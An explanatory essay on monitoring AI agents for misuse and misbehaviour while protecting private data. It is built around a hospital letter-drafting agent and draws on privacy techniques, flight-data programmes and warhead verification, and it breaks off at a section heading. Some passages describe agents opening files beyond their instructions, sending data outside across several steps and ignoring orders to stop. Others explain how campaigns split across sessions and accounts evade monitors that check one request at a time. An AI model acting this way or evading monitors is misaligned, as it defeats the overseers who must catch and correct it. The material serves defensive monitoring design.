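# Monitoring AI systems without exposing user data or unrelated software

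## What is to be kept apart, and from whom?

Monitoring an AI system means watching it while people use it, to catch misuse by users and misbehaviour by the system. The monitor may be a person or a program. Most of these systems are built on a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. Many are now agents, which use tools to run commands, open files or send messages over many steps, and they can do harm well before anyone reads what they wrote.

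AI systems handle private information. The content of an interaction consists of prompts, responses, the model's written reasoning, files and the results of tool calls, and it may include a diagnosis or a draft contract. The metadata includes the time, the account, the length and the tools the model used. An agent also often shares its machine with software that is unrelated to AI and that a monitor has no reason to watch. The question is how a company, a customer, an outside auditor or a government can check what the AI does without seeing the rest. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, by Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, gives the example of a therapy app. The model's owner has to check that its output stays within guidelines without learning anything personal from the user's words or the model's reply.

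### A hospital, its letters and its payroll

Suppose a hospital buys access to a language model and sets up an agent to draft letters to patients and their family doctors. The agent's software runs on a server rented from a cloud company, which also runs the hospital's patient records and payroll software. At each step, the agent's software sends text to the provider, the company that runs the model, and gets back the next command. Under its instructions, the agent may open the record of the patient concerned, write a draft and save it for a doctor to sign. It may not send anything or open anything else.

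One morning a payroll clerk notices that something opened a salary file at three o'clock, when no payroll job was due. An AI agent may have opened it, but it could equally have been a backup program or a colleague working late. Someone has to find out whether the agent exceeded its instructions, and the evidence is in a log that mixes entries from all three and is stored alongside letters about people's illnesses.

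At least six parties have an interest in how that search goes, and each has something to hide from some of the others.

| Party | In the example | What it may want to hide, and from whom |
|---|---|---|
| User | A doctor who asks for letters | Her patients' details, from the provider, the cloud company, the auditor and the state; her own half-formed questions to the agent, from her employer as well |
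| Customer | The hospital | Patient files and salaries, from the provider, the cloud company and the auditor; salaries, from the doctors too; its own lapses, from the state |
| Provider | The company that runs the model | The model's weights, from everyone; the rules of its misuse detectors, from users and customers who might evade them |
| Cloud company | The owner of the server | The workloads of its other clients and the details of its security, from everyone who rents or inspects a machine |
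| Outside auditor | A firm that the parties bring in to settle the matter | Its test questions, from the provider; which days of the log it means to sample, from the hospital and its doctors; its other clients' affairs, from the cloud company and the state |
| State | A health regulator | Who complained, from the hospital and its staff; which companies it is investigating, from the provider, the cloud company and perhaps the auditor |

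The table leaves out the patients in the letters and the staff on the payroll because they never interact with the agent. Both groups have a great deal at stake, and they depend on other people to keep their information private.

The provider keeps its weights secret and the auditor its test questions, and each secret hinders the other side's work. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has a copy of them has the model. Bluemke and colleagues give three reasons for keeping them secret. First, a company wants to protect its competitive position. Second, once the weights are public, the company can no longer see how people use the model or stop a dangerous use. Third, a company that publishes its weights decides for everyone that a technology with harmful uses should be freely available.

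The auditor has a different reason for keeping the test questions secret. A model trained on them will score higher than its abilities warrant, which makes a leaked test close to worthless. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) cites evidence that this inflation grows with the amount of leaked material and the size of the model. An auditor who tests through the provider's ordinary interface sends the provider the questions in plain text. A contract helps, and so does zero data retention (a provider's undertaking not to keep prompts and responses after processing a request), but the questions can still end up in a later training run by accident. The auditor could ask for a copy of the weights and run the test in private, but the provider wants to avoid handing them over.

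One solution is for one party to trust another. *TRUCE* (2024) considers the possible arrangements: the owner of the questions trusts the owner of the model, the owner of the model trusts the owner of the questions, or both trust a third party. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) assumes less trust. The provider shares no weights, the auditor shows its tests only to a regulator, and the audit runs on a machine owned by a company that neither the provider nor the auditor trusts.

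*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, combined with continuing assessment against relevant standards. Under this definition, auditors have deep, secure access to non-public information, but the paper reports that most third-party assessments today rely on public information and publicly accessible products. Such an assessment would not help the hospital, because nothing about the night in question is public.

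### Three separations

"Keep private things out of it" can mean several things, and it is easy to mistake achieving one for achieving them all. A monitor may need to separate the AI's conduct from the user's content, recording which files the agent opened but not what they contain. It may need to separate AI activity from other software, so that it doesn't monitor the payroll and records systems. Or it may need to separate detecting a problem from identifying a person, so that a hospital can learn that a salary file was open when it should not have been, without its auditor learning whose file it was.

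Suppose the hospital removes all contents from the server's log and gives the auditor the rest, where each line shows a time, an account, an action and a file name. The auditor can then see what was done without seeing the contents, but the log still exposes activity in other software, such as when the payroll ran and which nurse opened which record on the psychiatric ward. If the file names contain patient numbers and the accounts carry staff names, nearly every line can be linked to a person.

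If the hospital instead filters the log by account and hands over only the agent's full record, the auditor doesn't see the payroll's own jobs or the nurses' work. But that record includes the agent's prompts and the results of its tool calls, so the auditor sees patients' names and diagnoses along with the agent's commands. The filter also has to select entries by which program acted, whatever that program touched. Deleting every line that mentions payroll would protect the payroll but destroy the evidence, because the suspected offence is an AI opening a file that belongs to other software.

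The third possibility is a safety signal, a short automated report that a kind of misbehaviour occurred, sent without the content, such as "one file opened outside the permitted set this week". That report identifies nobody, but a program had to read the log, and perhaps the letters, to produce it. If the program ran on the auditor's own computers, the auditor has received everything, including the content and the payroll. The hospital will also eventually need more than the signal, because it will want to tell the person whose salary leaked.

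*Security without Dystopia*, an essay on surveillance and its limits, suggests a way to handle that last step. A system could supply evidence of particular actions with the identities removed, and people could restore the identities only when they have the appropriate permission. The same institution can need names for one purpose and not for another. *Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs)* (2023), guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, gives another hospital example. The hospital must know who its patients are to treat them, so it cannot use a technique that blurs their identities. But when it shares data with researchers who study regional trends in COVID-19, it can send artificial records that reproduce the statistical patterns of the real ones.

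Conduct cannot always be separated from content, either. If the instructions had also forbidden the agent to mention a patient's HIV status in a letter to an employer, a breach would be in the letter's wording, and a list of opened files would not reveal it.

### Structured transparency

The same problem arises in other fields, and *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) sets out a common vocabulary for it, crediting the term "structured transparency" to the researcher Eric Drexler. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces standards set in advance about who should be able to know what, when they should know it, and what they should be able to do with the knowledge. A secret ballot, for example, lets everyone learn the count without learning how a neighbour voted. A bomb-sniffing dog lets its handler learn that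 a bag is safe without learning anything else about its contents. The idea draws on work by Helen Nissenbaum and her co-authors on "contextual integrity", which holds that people care more that information flows appropriately than that it is restricted. A patient, for instance, tells a doctor things that she would not want the payroll department to hear.

Two obstacles come up constantly. Trask and colleagues call one the copy problem, which is that no technical limit stops people from doing what they like with information once they receive it. The other is the bundling problem, which is that it is hard to share one fact without revealing others. A driver's licence proves that its holder is old enough to enter a bar, but it also reveals every other detail on the card. Cutting out the date of birth would not help, because the scrap would prove nothing. The hospital's log has the same problem,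 since the one line about the salary file means little without the lines around it. Bluemke and colleagues add an edit problem, which is that the recipient cannot tell whether the sender changed the information before passing it on. Bringing in a trusted inspector eases all three problems but creates a new party who knows everything, and leaves open who would oversee the inspector.

Trask and colleagues break structured transparency into five parts, and they illustrate each with an ordinary letter in the post.

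*Input privacy* is the ability to process information without seeing it. An envelope provides this for a letter, since the postal service carries the contents without reading them. In the hospital, a check would run over the log and the drafts without the auditor's staff, the provider or the cloud company seeing either.

*Output privacy* means that the recipient of a result should not be able to use it to work out information that was meant to stay hidden. An auditor's finding that "the agent opened the file of a consultant in cardiology who joined in March" contains no name, but many people at the hospital would know who it was. "The agent opened one file outside its instructions" is safer. Answers that are harmless individually can also identify someone when combined, if the auditor may ask about one ward after another until only one person is left.

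*Input verification* provides assurance about where the information came from, as a signature does on a letter. The hospital has a motive to clean up the log before anyone sees it, so the auditor needs some guarantee that the log is the one the server wrote, with no lines missing. If the auditor also wants to test the model, it needs to know that the provider has supplied the version that was drafting letters that night, not a later one that behaves better.

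*Output verification* gives assurance about how the data was processed. Trask and colleagues compare it to a wax seal, and to a tax auditor who checks that a company's payments to its employees followed the rules. If the check on the hospital's log returns "no breach", the hospital's regulator will want to know that the agreed check really ran, that it covered the whole night, and that nobody weakened it.

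*Flow governance* determines who can change the arrangement. One party may have sole control, like the recipient of a letter shipped in a safe who alone has the combination. The hospital's case is closer to a bank deposit box that needs several keys. Somebody will eventually want to attach a name to the salary file or extend the check from one night to a whole year, and the hospital might require both its data protection officer and the auditor to agree first.

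These five parts are in tension. With paper records, a verifier has to look at the data to verify it, so more assurance has meant less privacy. Not every case needs all five parts. For example, Trask and colleagues expect that nobody has a reason to falsify smart electricity meter readings, so they conclude that input and output verification are probably unnecessary there. In the hospital's case, verification matters as much as privacy, because the hospital would like to hear that its agent behaved well, the provider would like to hear the same about its model, and both supply evidence.

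The five parts cover two of the three separations. Input privacy protects the content of the letters, and output privacy and flow governance together keep detection separate from identification. None of the five determines which log lines belong to the agent and which to other software, so someone has to sort the lines before it is clear what input to protect.

The framework also doesn't determine what the rules should be. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that someone with bad intentions could train an algorithm on people's online activity under perfect encryption, with every individual's data protected, and then use the results to manipulate them. Likewise, the hospital could build a flawless system for finding out which doctors complain about management. The framework does offer an order of work. OpenMined's *Structured Transparency*, an introduction for non-specialists, recommends breaking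 an information flow into its separate problems before choosing technologies, because the technologies keep changing.

### The basic techniques

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change a published result. The usual method is to add random noise, either to the statistics or to each person's figures before they leave that person's device. In an example from the Information Commissioner's Office, a phone used for 300 minutes in a month reports 250. A health ministry could use the technique to publish how often letter-writing agents strayed across the country's hospitals. Small groups need more noise because they stand out more, as Gary Howarth of NIST, the US standards institute, explains. Differential privacy suits broad trends, but it is the wrong tool for checking whether one agent opened one file at three in the morning, because the noise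 is meant to obscure single cases.

A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated part of a computer, designed so that the machine's operator cannot read its contents. Technical writers usually call it a trusted execution environment, and Schnabl and colleagues describe it as "a small, shielded, encrypted computer inside a computer". The hospital could run the auditor's check in an enclave on the rented server, so that the cloud company that owns the machine would not see the log. The enclave protects the data that goes in, but it does not limit what the program outputs, so a program that prints the whole log would reveal it to anyone who receives the output.

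Attestation is a signed statement by hardware of which program is running inside it. Another party can check the statement remotely before handing over anything secret. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference document for internet engineers by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the example of a manufacturer who sells devices with a machine-learning model inside and wants to hide the model even from the buyer. The manufacturer's server releases the key to the model only after the device has passed the check. The hospital could treat its log in the same way, and release it only to an enclave that is running the agreed program. Attestation does not show whether the agreed program is any good. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of a system, from trust, a choice that someone makes about it.

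A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a person can prove that she is over 18 without disclosing her date of birth. In principle, a provider could prove that the model that answered the hospital is the one the auditor tested, while keeping the weights secret. The statement being proved can still be personal information, as a person's being over 18 is.

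Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. It usually works by splitting each party's figure into random-looking fragments and distributing them among the parties. The Information Commissioner's Office gives a simplified example in which three organisations spent £10,000, £15,000 and £20,000. The first splits its £10,000 into £5,000, £2,000 and £3,000, keeps one piece and sends one to each of the others, which do the same with their own figures. Each organisation then adds up the pieces it holds, and combining the three sums gives the average of £15,000 without revealing what any of them spent. Three hospitals using the same AI agent could count their total incidents this way without disclosing their individual counts.

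According to the Information Commissioner's Office, enclaves, zero-knowledge proofs and multi-party computation all provide input privacy, but none provides output privacy on its own. Differential privacy does the reverse, so people combine the techniques. The OECD's *Sharing trustworthy AI models with privacy‑enhancing technologies* also says that one technique can make up for the limits of another, but finds that balancing usefulness, efficiency and ease of use remains difficult. For the hospital, a reasonable first design would run the auditor's check in an enclave, use attestation to confirm which program is running there, and release only a one-word answer. That answer would still depend on the log being complete when it entered the enclave. If someone at the hospital had deleted the three o'clock line the day before, the answer would be wrong even though its signature was valid.

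## How much must a monitor see to find a problem?

Even with a complete log and a trustworthy check, the hospital has to decide how much a monitor should see. That depends on the fault, since some faults show up in a list of times and accounts, while others appear only when someone combines weeks of work from several accounts.

### Five levels of visibility

The table lists five levels of access a monitor might have, from least to most. Each level after the first would reveal the fault that the previous level misses.

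| What the monitor sees | A fault it reveals | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | The agent's account is busy at three in the morning, when no doctor has asked for a letter | A letter to an employer mentions a patient's HIV status |
| The model's responses only | The letter that mentions HIV | A letter includes a detail that the doctor's prompt told the agent to leave out |
| One whole exchange, prompt and response | The letter that ignores the doctor's prompt | The agent opens a record at one step and sends a summary of it outside the hospital two steps later |
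| A whole session with its tool calls | The summary that left the hospital | Someone divides a harmful job among several accounts, and each part looks harmless |
| Sessions linked across time and accounts | The divided job | The same person does part of the job with another company's model |

Metadata, such as the times and volumes of requests, exposes the least and can still help find problems. For example, traffic at unusual hours or in unusual amounts may indicate that someone has stolen an API key, the code a customer's software uses to identify itself to the provider. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, an announcement from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives stolen credentials as one reason to monitor traffic for abnormal behaviour. But monitoring times and volumes will not reveal a thief whose traffic resembles the owner's.

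A monitor can catch far more problems when it sees whole sessions instead of single exchanges. *NEXUS* (2026) reports a test of a safety monitor for tool-using agents on 120 sessions. In one session, the agent read a sensitive file, summarised it, and then sent the contents to an outside address. The monitor caught every critical turn in the test when it had a memory of the session, but missed them all without one, because no single step contained the whole unsafe pattern. A perfect score on 120 sessions doesn't show that the monitor would do as well on real traffic, but its failure without memory is what one would expect.

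Each level also exposes more. The metadata of one doctor's requests shows when she works, while her linked sessions show which patients worry her and what she had to look up. That is a reason to find out how well a monitor can find problems with less data.

### Watching only the model's side

In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft tried the second level on psychological harm. Whether a chatbot harms someone depends on that person's circumstances and may become clear only over many conversations, so a monitor cannot observe the harm directly. The researchers instead look for model behaviour that could plausibly lead to harm and is visible in a single response.

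They chose eight such behaviours. In four of them, the model claims to be conscious, to have a human life story, to have a body or to feel emotions. In the other four, it asks the user to stay for its own sake, presents itself as a substitute for human company, promises to agree with the user whatever the evidence, or helps the user invade someone else's privacy. Detecting one of these behaviours is not evidence that anyone was harmed.

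The training data is artificial. A language model wrote prompts meant to provoke each behaviour and played the user in conversations of up to six turns, and other models replied. A model then judged each reply three times against each definition, and the majority verdict became the label. This produced 47,062 responses and 373,873 labels, of which 2.7% were positive. As a check, one person labelled 644 of the responses, and the automatic labels agreed with 92.4% of their 2,959 judgements.

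The best detector has two stages. First, a classifier that needs little compute picks out likely cases from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A language model then reads only those cases. On human-labelled responses not used in training, 86% of the detector's flags were right (a precision of 0.86) and it found 76% of the real instances (a recall of 0.76), averaged over the eight behaviours. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.79, compared with 0.77 for the language model alone and 0.74 for the classifier alone. Claims of emotion were the hardest to detect, and no system scored above 0.58 on them.

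Results on other data were more mixed. The cascade's estimated precision was 76% on conversations with the companion chatbot Replika that users had posted on Reddit. This estimate has a wide margin of error because it is based on a sample of 100 flags. The language model alone flagged 27% of Replika's replies for claiming a physical body. Many of those replies contained role-play stage directions, which the training data did not include.

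On WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot conversations, the classifier reduced calls to the language model by 97.1%. However, the paper reports that the cascade flagged 1.5% of responses while the language model alone flagged 0.4%. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the cascade flags a response only when the language model also flags it, so it should not flag more than the language model does alone. Small variations in the model's answers between runs could hardly explain a gap this large.

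Companies commonly validate a detector by having staff read a sample of the live conversations it flags. Akpinar and colleagues propose testing the detector before release on artificial conversations and on outside collections of real ones, so that nobody has to routinely read customers' conversations. They would also encrypt the results, limit access to them, delete them once they are no longer needed, and never use them to judge an individual user.

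The proposal is sensible, but the Replika result suggests that it could miss problems when researchers cannot read real conversations. The researchers noticed the role-play problem because they could read conversations posted on Reddit, but a hospital's letters would not be public. The researchers concede that a detector's probability estimates may not carry over to live traffic. They also could not measure how many instances the detector missed in the outside collections, because nobody had labelled those in full.

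A monitor that reads only the responses can still see private information. A chatbot's answer to a question about a diagnosis will usually mention the diagnosis, and every letter the hospital's agent writes counts as a response.

### The argument for linking interactions

OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that a monitor sometimes needs the highest of the five levels. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing checks for zero-retention customers judge each interaction separately, and that some serious risks are visible only across several interactions. Its examples are people who repeatedly probe the safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research, and an agent that continues after its user has told it to stop.

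Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives another example, a person who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt hoping one will work. It also cites espionage and extortion campaigns that become visible only when many requests are examined together. Anthropic concludes that it has to keep prompts and outputs temporarily. From June 2026, it required 30 days of retention for its most capable models, including for customers who previously had zero data retention.

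A monitor needs different kinds of memory for these cases. To catch an agent that ignores an order to stop, it needs the order and what the agent did next, which will often be in the same session. To catch the hundreds of variations, it needs a way to detect similar requests. It needs to link accounts only to catch the work split across them.

Anthropic gave a detailed example of such work in its September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which covers misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A group of Chinese-speaking operators targeted roughly fifty organisations, including energy, healthcare and finance companies and several government agencies. They took students' personal data from an education-technology company, and citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

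The group did several things at once, including intrusions, surveys of foreign government networks, malware development and a search for flaws in security products. A lead agent divided tasks among many subagents. The operators saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions so that each new session could pick up the campaign where the last one stopped. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the group.

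*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) presents the operation as the kind of attack that screening one request at a time can miss. This is plausible because a subagent's share of the work might pass for ordinary security testing. But Anthropic does not compare what it found with what request-by-request screening would have caught, and attempts to break into live systems may well have looked suspicious in a single session. The case is good evidence that campaigns extend over many sessions, but much weaker evidence about how much text a provider has to store to find them.

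*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) makes a controlled comparison between monitors with and without memory. The baseline monitor scores one agent conversation at a time. The version with memory also embeds each conversation and groups it with similar ones from other accounts. When a group accumulates enough suspicion, a language model reads its most suspicious conversations together.

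In a simulation with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor with memory caught 65.8% of attack campaigns while refusing 1.47% of harmless conversations. The best version of the baseline caught 55% at the same rate of false refusals. With only ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, monitors caught 81% to 87% with memory and 75% without, at roughly similar rates of false refusals. Linking therefore helps, but Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic becomes very large, and a real provider may have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

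### Does anyone have to keep the text?

A system must keep some information to detect a pattern over time, as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out in *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS. In his view, OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much raw content a monitor needs in addition to derived features, which are computed from the content and include counts, embeddings and short summaries.

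For several of the companies' own examples, derived features seem to be enough to detect a problem. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for prompts that closely resemble ones the model has already refused. A monitor could do that with only embeddings of the refused prompts. The session memory in *NEXUS* included a list of sensitive items that the agent had exposed and a count of unsafe attempts. The Microsoft detector could work similarly. In 705 conversations from a study of people with delusions linked to chatbot use, a behaviour that had just appeared was 3.6 to 7.3 times more likely than usual to appear in the next response. A running count of flags could therefore give a monitor some useful information.

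OpenAI already uses summaries for this purpose in ChatGPT. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, which the company keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious safety concerns. In tests across several conversations, OpenAI's safety updates improved the rate of safe responses by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI ran these tests itself, on conversations built to imitate high-risk situations. They measured how well the model replied, so they don't show how many dangerous users a monitor would find. The notes scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some notes about people in distress were presumably inaccurate.

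Keeping more text does not always improve detection. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) gave a language model the full log of prompts from many sessions. The model's recall fell by about half when it was tested on attacks that no single session revealed. A version that kept only the 50 most telling fragments had no comparable drop. The test was small, with 54 scenarios in each set and models from a single family, and the paper's only author works for a company in the field. Keeping fragments also still exposes some of what people wrote.

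Other evidence suggests that a monitor may need to see more. *Magnet* (2026) finds that compressing a user's history into a single simple measure can lose the signal among irrelevant material, and recommends tracking what the user has got the system to produce over time. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, embeddings were enough to group conversations, but the language model that made the final decision had to read the text, so the system kept suspicious conversations.

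Derived features are also limited because someone has to choose them in advance. If a new kind of misuse comes to light in March, a provider can search any text it kept from February, but counters from that month will help only if they recorded something relevant. Derived features also aren't always less sensitive than the text. A note that a particular user spoke of suicide last week may be more private than almost anything else she typed.

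On balance, the evidence supports keeping some information across interactions, and keeping the text of the small share that look suspicious long enough to confirm or dismiss the suspicion. It does not establish that a provider must hold every prompt and response for 30 days. Both companies are now building systems that still store the text but leave it under the customer's control, so the provider does not need to be able to read it.

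### How many innocent conversations people read

When a detector flags a conversation, someone may have to read it to check whether it is harmful. Harmful interactions are rare, so even an accurate detector can send reviewers many harmless ones.

Suppose that 10 of 10 million interactions are harmful. A detector catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

- True flags: 10 × 0.9 = 9
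- False flags: 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

With 9 true flags and 10,000 false ones, more than 99.9% of the flags are false, even though the error rate is only 0.1%. A second automated stage could examine only the flagged interactions. If it passes on 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, 9 × 0.9 ≈ 8 true flags and 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 false ones remain.

| What people read | Harmful interactions found | Innocent interactions read | Innocent ones read for each harmful one found |
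|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10 | 9,999,990 | About 1,000,000 |
| Flags from the first stage | 9 | About 10,000 | About 1,100 |
| Flags that pass both stages | About 8 | About 100 | About 12 |

Programs read all 10 million interactions either way, but the second stage keeps people from having to read about 9,900 harmless ones. It also misses roughly one more harmful interaction. The second stage makes human review feasible. At ten minutes per flag, one person would need about 1,670 hours, or most of a working year, to review everything the first stage flags, but only 18 hours to review what remains after the second.

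The 1% in the example is optimistic because it applies to interactions the first detector has already wrongly flagged, and a second detector that makes similar mistakes will clear fewer of them. If the second detector passed 20% of the false flags on to human reviewers, they would read 2,000 innocent interactions.

Published error rates are also often higher than those in the example. Brown and colleagues report a rate of 1.47% for a system that already has a second stage. Across 10 million harmless conversations, that rate would mean about 147,000 wrong refusals. The Microsoft cascade's precision of 0.86 was measured on a sample chosen to include plenty of positive cases. In ordinary traffic, where the behaviours are rarer, a smaller share of its flags would be right.

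A false flag exposes more innocent conversations when the monitor links conversations across accounts. To decide whether 20 conversations from different accounts belong to one attack, a reader may have to open all 20. At that rate, 100 false flags would expose 2,000 innocent conversations.

Who reads the flagged material also matters. Under Anthropic's new arrangement, the flags go to the customer, who has to staff the queue of alerts, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. This is probably an improvement for the hospital's patients, because the reader can be someone already bound by medical confidentiality. But the doctor who typed a half-formed question may prefer to have it read by a stranger at the provider than by a colleague.

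## How do other fields search private material for problems?

People who read flagged material, at the provider or the hospital, need rules about what they may open and when they may learn someone's name. Airlines, weapons inspectors, prosecutors and photo services have tried to write such rules, with very different results.

### Flight recorders and the gatekeeper

Many airlines study data from ordinary flights as well as from accidents, hoping to notice a bad habit before it causes a crash. In the United States these programmes go by the name of Flight Operational Quality Assurance, or FOQA, and they are voluntary. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, describes the usual procedure in its guidance, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004):

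1. A recorder on the aircraft stores measurements such as speed, height and bank angle, most of them once a second. Some recorders can store more than 2,000 different measurements.
2. Maintenance staff collect the data every few days and send it to the airline's safety office. Software there hides anything that could identify the crew, then looks for "events", which are departures from limits that the airline chose in advance. One example is a descent faster than 1,000 feet per minute on approach.
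3. An analyst checks whether each event is real. A faulty sensor can produce a false one, and so can a legitimate manoeuvre, such as a switch to a parallel runway.
4. A monitoring team, with members from the airline and from its pilots, reviews the valid events and looks for patterns.
5. If the team needs to know what happened in the cockpit, a gatekeeper looks up the crew and speaks to them. The gatekeeper is typically a working captain chosen by the pilots' association, and nobody can follow up with a pilot unless the gatekeeper agrees.

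The limits can have several levels. An airline might just count flights that bank more than 45 degrees, but consider contacting the crew at 60. The gatekeeper's access is also temporary. In the FAA's model plan for airlines, analysts have seven business days after the data arrives to check whether an event is genuine. The airline then permanently removes the identifying details, so nobody can contact the crew.

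The FAA sees much less. It gets summary statistics, normally at a quarterly meeting on the airline's premises where no data is handed over. If the airline does release figures, it generally removes its name first.

Pilots accept all this largely because there are limits on how the data can be used against them. Under the model plan, the airline promises never to discipline a pilot on the basis of the data. A US Department of Transportation rule also bars the FAA from using data from an approved programme in enforcement, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In return, the airline has to act on what it finds, and the FAA can withdraw its approval if the airline ignores a dangerous trend. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*, regulators, airlines and unions spent about ten years on the legal protections before the 2004 guidance appeared, although some European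 airlines had been running similar programmes since the 1980s or earlier.

The FAA reported that airlines with flight-data monitoring programmes agreed that the programmes had prevented serious incidents and accidents. This evidence comes from the participants themselves, and the FAA concedes that it is almost impossible to put a value on accidents that did not happen. Combined data from many flights is less personal than the details of a single flight, and it has also been more useful for tracing the causes of recurring problems. For example, if every type of aircraft descends too fast into one airport, the cause may be the airport's procedures rather than any one pilot.

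The hospital could copy much of this to learn about its agent's mistakes. It could count the files the agent opened outside the permitted set on each ward, and let a doctor chosen by the staff speak to a colleague when the figures make no sense. This approach works much less well for deliberate misuse. Pilots want to land safely and have reason to cooperate, whereas someone using an AI model to plan a break-in does not. The promise not to punish also excludes deliberate acts, which are what a misuse monitor is meant to detect.

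### Warheads behind an information barrier

In arms control, the two sides trust each other far less. Past agreements between the United States and Russia limited deployed weapons, which inspectors could count by looking at silos, submarines and bombers. A treaty covering stored warheads would require inspectors to confirm that a container holds a real warhead. A measurement detailed enough to confirm this could also reveal how the warhead is built.

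The usual proposal for verifying nuclear warheads is an information barrier, a device or procedure that measures something secret and reveals only an agreed answer. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) describes the typical form. The instrument takes the sensitive measurement, analyses it internally, and shows a green light for a pass or a red light for a fail. Some instruments check for agreed attributes, such as more than a minimum mass of plutonium. Others compare the object with a template, a measurement of a warhead that both sides already accept as genuine. Checking attributes can avoid the use of classified items, but the two sides first have to agree on which properties matter, and cheating is easier because the host knows exactly what the test will miss.

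Both sides have to trust the device. The host, who owns the warhead, has to confirm that the device won't store or leak the design, a check specialists call certification. The inspector has to confirm that the light reflects a real measurement and that no one has rigged it to show green whatever is in the container, which is called authentication. These checks conflict. The device will most likely stay with the host between inspections, which gives the host time to tamper with it. But if the inspector could take it apart after a measurement, they might find secret data still inside.

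Britain and Norway began working on this problem together in 2007. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, they reversed their real positions. Norway played a nuclear-armed host, and Britain played an inspector from a country without nuclear weapons. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for plutonium in a mock weapon. The project showed that two countries could jointly design an information barrier and build an inspection around it, even though only one had weapons secrets to protect. Because the weapon was a mock-up, the exercise tested the procedure better than it tested the instrument. Researchers have since proposed similar barriers for AI chips.

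*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) describes a different approach, in which nobody records the secret measurement. A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead to an array of detectors, with denser parts of the warhead letting fewer neutrons through. The host loads every detector with a starting count before the test, out of the inspector's sight. Princeton Alumni Weekly compares these starting counts to a photographic negative of the reference warhead.

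Suppose the two sides agree on a final count of N for every detector. If the reference warhead would add r neutrons to a detector, the host preloads that detector with N − r. The object under test then adds t neutrons, for a final count of N − r + t. If the object matches the reference, t equals r and the final count is N. The table uses invented counts, with N set to 5,000.

| Detector | Preloaded count | Added by a genuine warhead | Final count | Added by a fake | Final count |
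|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,200 | 1,800 | 5,000 | 1,800 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 4,100 | 900 | 5,000 | 1,500 | 5,600 |
| 3 | 2,600 | 2,400 | 5,000 | 2,400 | 5,000 |

With a genuine warhead, every detector ends at a count of about 5,000, give or take about 71 (the square root of 5,000) from random variation. The inspector sees uniform counts that don't reveal the warhead's shape. With the fake, which is missing some plutonium, too many neutrons reach the second detector.

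The host could cheat by preparing a second set of detectors to match the fake. To prevent this, the inspector decides at the last moment which preloaded array goes with the reference warhead and which with the object under test. If the arrays differ, the host has a 50% chance of escaping detection in one round and a (1/2)⁵ chance, or about 3%, in five. Glaser (2015), in slides for a talk at Los Alamos, gives the inspector's confidence after five rounds as 95%.

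The evidence that the physics works is encouraging. Glaser and colleagues simulated the 2012 version, which used random starting counts instead of a negative, and could detect the removal of 800 grams of plutonium. Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* reports that a team led by Sébastien Philippe at Princeton later showed it could compare objects without revealing sensitive information about them.

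In *Zero Knowledge Protocol* (2015), Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, were more doubtful about using the method in a real inspection. They liked the inspector's last-minute choice, which builds confidence even when the host owns the equipment, and the proposed detectors, which reduce the role of electronics by recording neutrons as physical bubbles. But the test shows only that objects are alike, so without a trusted reference warhead, they could all be empty containers. Someone therefore has to establish that a warhead is genuine and then guard it from one inspection to the next.

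The second weakness is that a failed test can reveal the warhead's design. When the counts do not cancel, part of the negative, which contains the design, remains visible. If the neutron beam never came on, the inspector would see the whole negative. Even a slightly misaligned warhead could leak a little information each time, so an honest host could lose secrets by mistake. Marleau and colleagues suggest pooling the detectors' contents before anyone counts them, so that the inspector cannot tell where the excess was. They are not certain that this would remove the leak entirely.

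A failed check on an AI system could create a similar problem. The hospital's auditor learns almost nothing from a result of "no breach", but after a "breach" the auditor will immediately ask which file was involved and whose it was. The parties have to agree before the first test on what happens if a check fails.

### Filter teams in criminal searches

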